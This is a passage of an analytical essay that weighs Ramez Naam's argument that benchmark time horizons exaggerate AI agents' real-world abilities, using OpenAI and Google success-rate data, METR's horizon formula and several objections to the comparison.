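Making tests harder doesn't address the objection that tests in general differ from work. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, makes the best current case that the exponential charts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. His comparison uses tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google gave AI agents as part of their own jobs.

Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the METR time horizon typical of that score, then compares this benchmark horizon with the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. For each company's own models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. For the best model from any company, the benchmark horizon for 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply real horizons of about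 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam also compares the company data with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from the AI Futures Project, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. But Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts, because events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The largest AI company was earning money at a rate of about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted. Both assessments can be right, since customers may pay a great deal for agents that still need help with most long jobs.

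OpenAI's method explains part of the gap. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge from records of agents' work whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates had risen since January, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

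OpenAI changed its method for a second report in November and counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the next table. The other two rows are rough estimates from applying METR's formula for the time horizon to the middle of each group, taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

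| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes that follow from Naam's ratios, and it hardly grows. This agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The 50% horizon, however, grew 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, within the range of METR's estimates for its own tasks. The same four success rates are therefore compatible with fast exponential growth at 50% reliability and almost no growth at 80%.

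The two horizons moved apart because the success curve became flatter. Agents improved greatly on long tasks, but METR's formula fits the October figures only if agents also fail a fair number of short ones. They probably do fail many short tasks in real work, because an agent that can handle a long task of an easier type can still fail a short task of a difficult type. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

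Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents, which would affect the figures for both horizons. If they learned to delegate the tasks agents do well, agents would succeed more often even if the models had not improved. If they started delegating harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

Other, weaker evidence also suggests that agents became more useful. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each OpenAI researcher had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, an elevenfold increase. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. But long running times don't prove that the agents did good work, and the respondents didn't have to make the trade. The researchers also complained about the agents'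 poor judgement and about "AI slop". However, they credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to produce key ideas for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, which strengthens the case that AI contributed to the later part of the fall in OpenAI's loss.

Google's evidence is closer to Naam's view. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, although it is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

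### Objections to the comparison

Naam's essay addresses three objections, starting with the choice of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Converting index points into hours magnifies errors. If the index rises by 16.6 points a year and the time horizon doubles every 131 days, each doubling corresponds to about six points, so a model whose score is six points too high would get a horizon twice as long as it should. But to produce a 33-fold gap by itself, the score would have to be about 30 points too high, or almost two years of progress, and the index can't be that far off.

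The conversion matters more for the figure of 133. Todd reports that the measured 80% horizon reached three hours in April, and doubling every 131 days would have brought it to about six hours by September. The comparison based on OpenAI's own models gives a similar 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes), while the other comparison gives 26.7 hours, about four times as long. Either the best model was far ahead of this trend or the conversion overstates its horizon, so the 33-fold gap is safer to cite.

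Impossible tasks could account for a larger share. METR checks that people can do its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix or to make a bad idea work. If 15% of tasks at every length became impossible, a model's 50% horizon of four hours would drop to 2.8 hours, and its 80% horizon of one hour would drop to 15 minutes. If 20% became impossible, the model could not reach 80% success at any task length.

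Assuming that some tasks are impossible also changes the trend. If 15% are impossible and b = 1 in METR's formula, the curve comes within four percentage points of all of OpenAI's success rates. The 80% horizon on the remaining tasks then rises from 16 minutes in March to 50 minutes in October, instead of barely moving. The 15% is invented, so this doesn't refute Naam, and a gap of about eightfold would remain. But it makes the 80% horizon weak evidence that practical ability is growing slowly.

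Another source of error is that the two measurements define human time differently. METR uses the times of newcomers, who can be about ten times slower than people who know the code. OpenAI uses software to estimate the time. If that estimate reflects what an experienced OpenAI researcher would need, the same job could count as one hour in OpenAI's data and ten in METR's. That difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

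The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Comparing those two companies' benchmark horizons with results from their own models answers most of this objection, because the comparison excludes Anthropic's models. It can't show how well Anthropic's agents perform at Anthropic. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speedup there (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but that figure describes benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings and isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI. A table of Anthropic's success rates by task length would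 be the most direct way to test whether the company is an exception.

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doesn't think AI has stalled. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But he doubts that AI's help with research will lead to runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.
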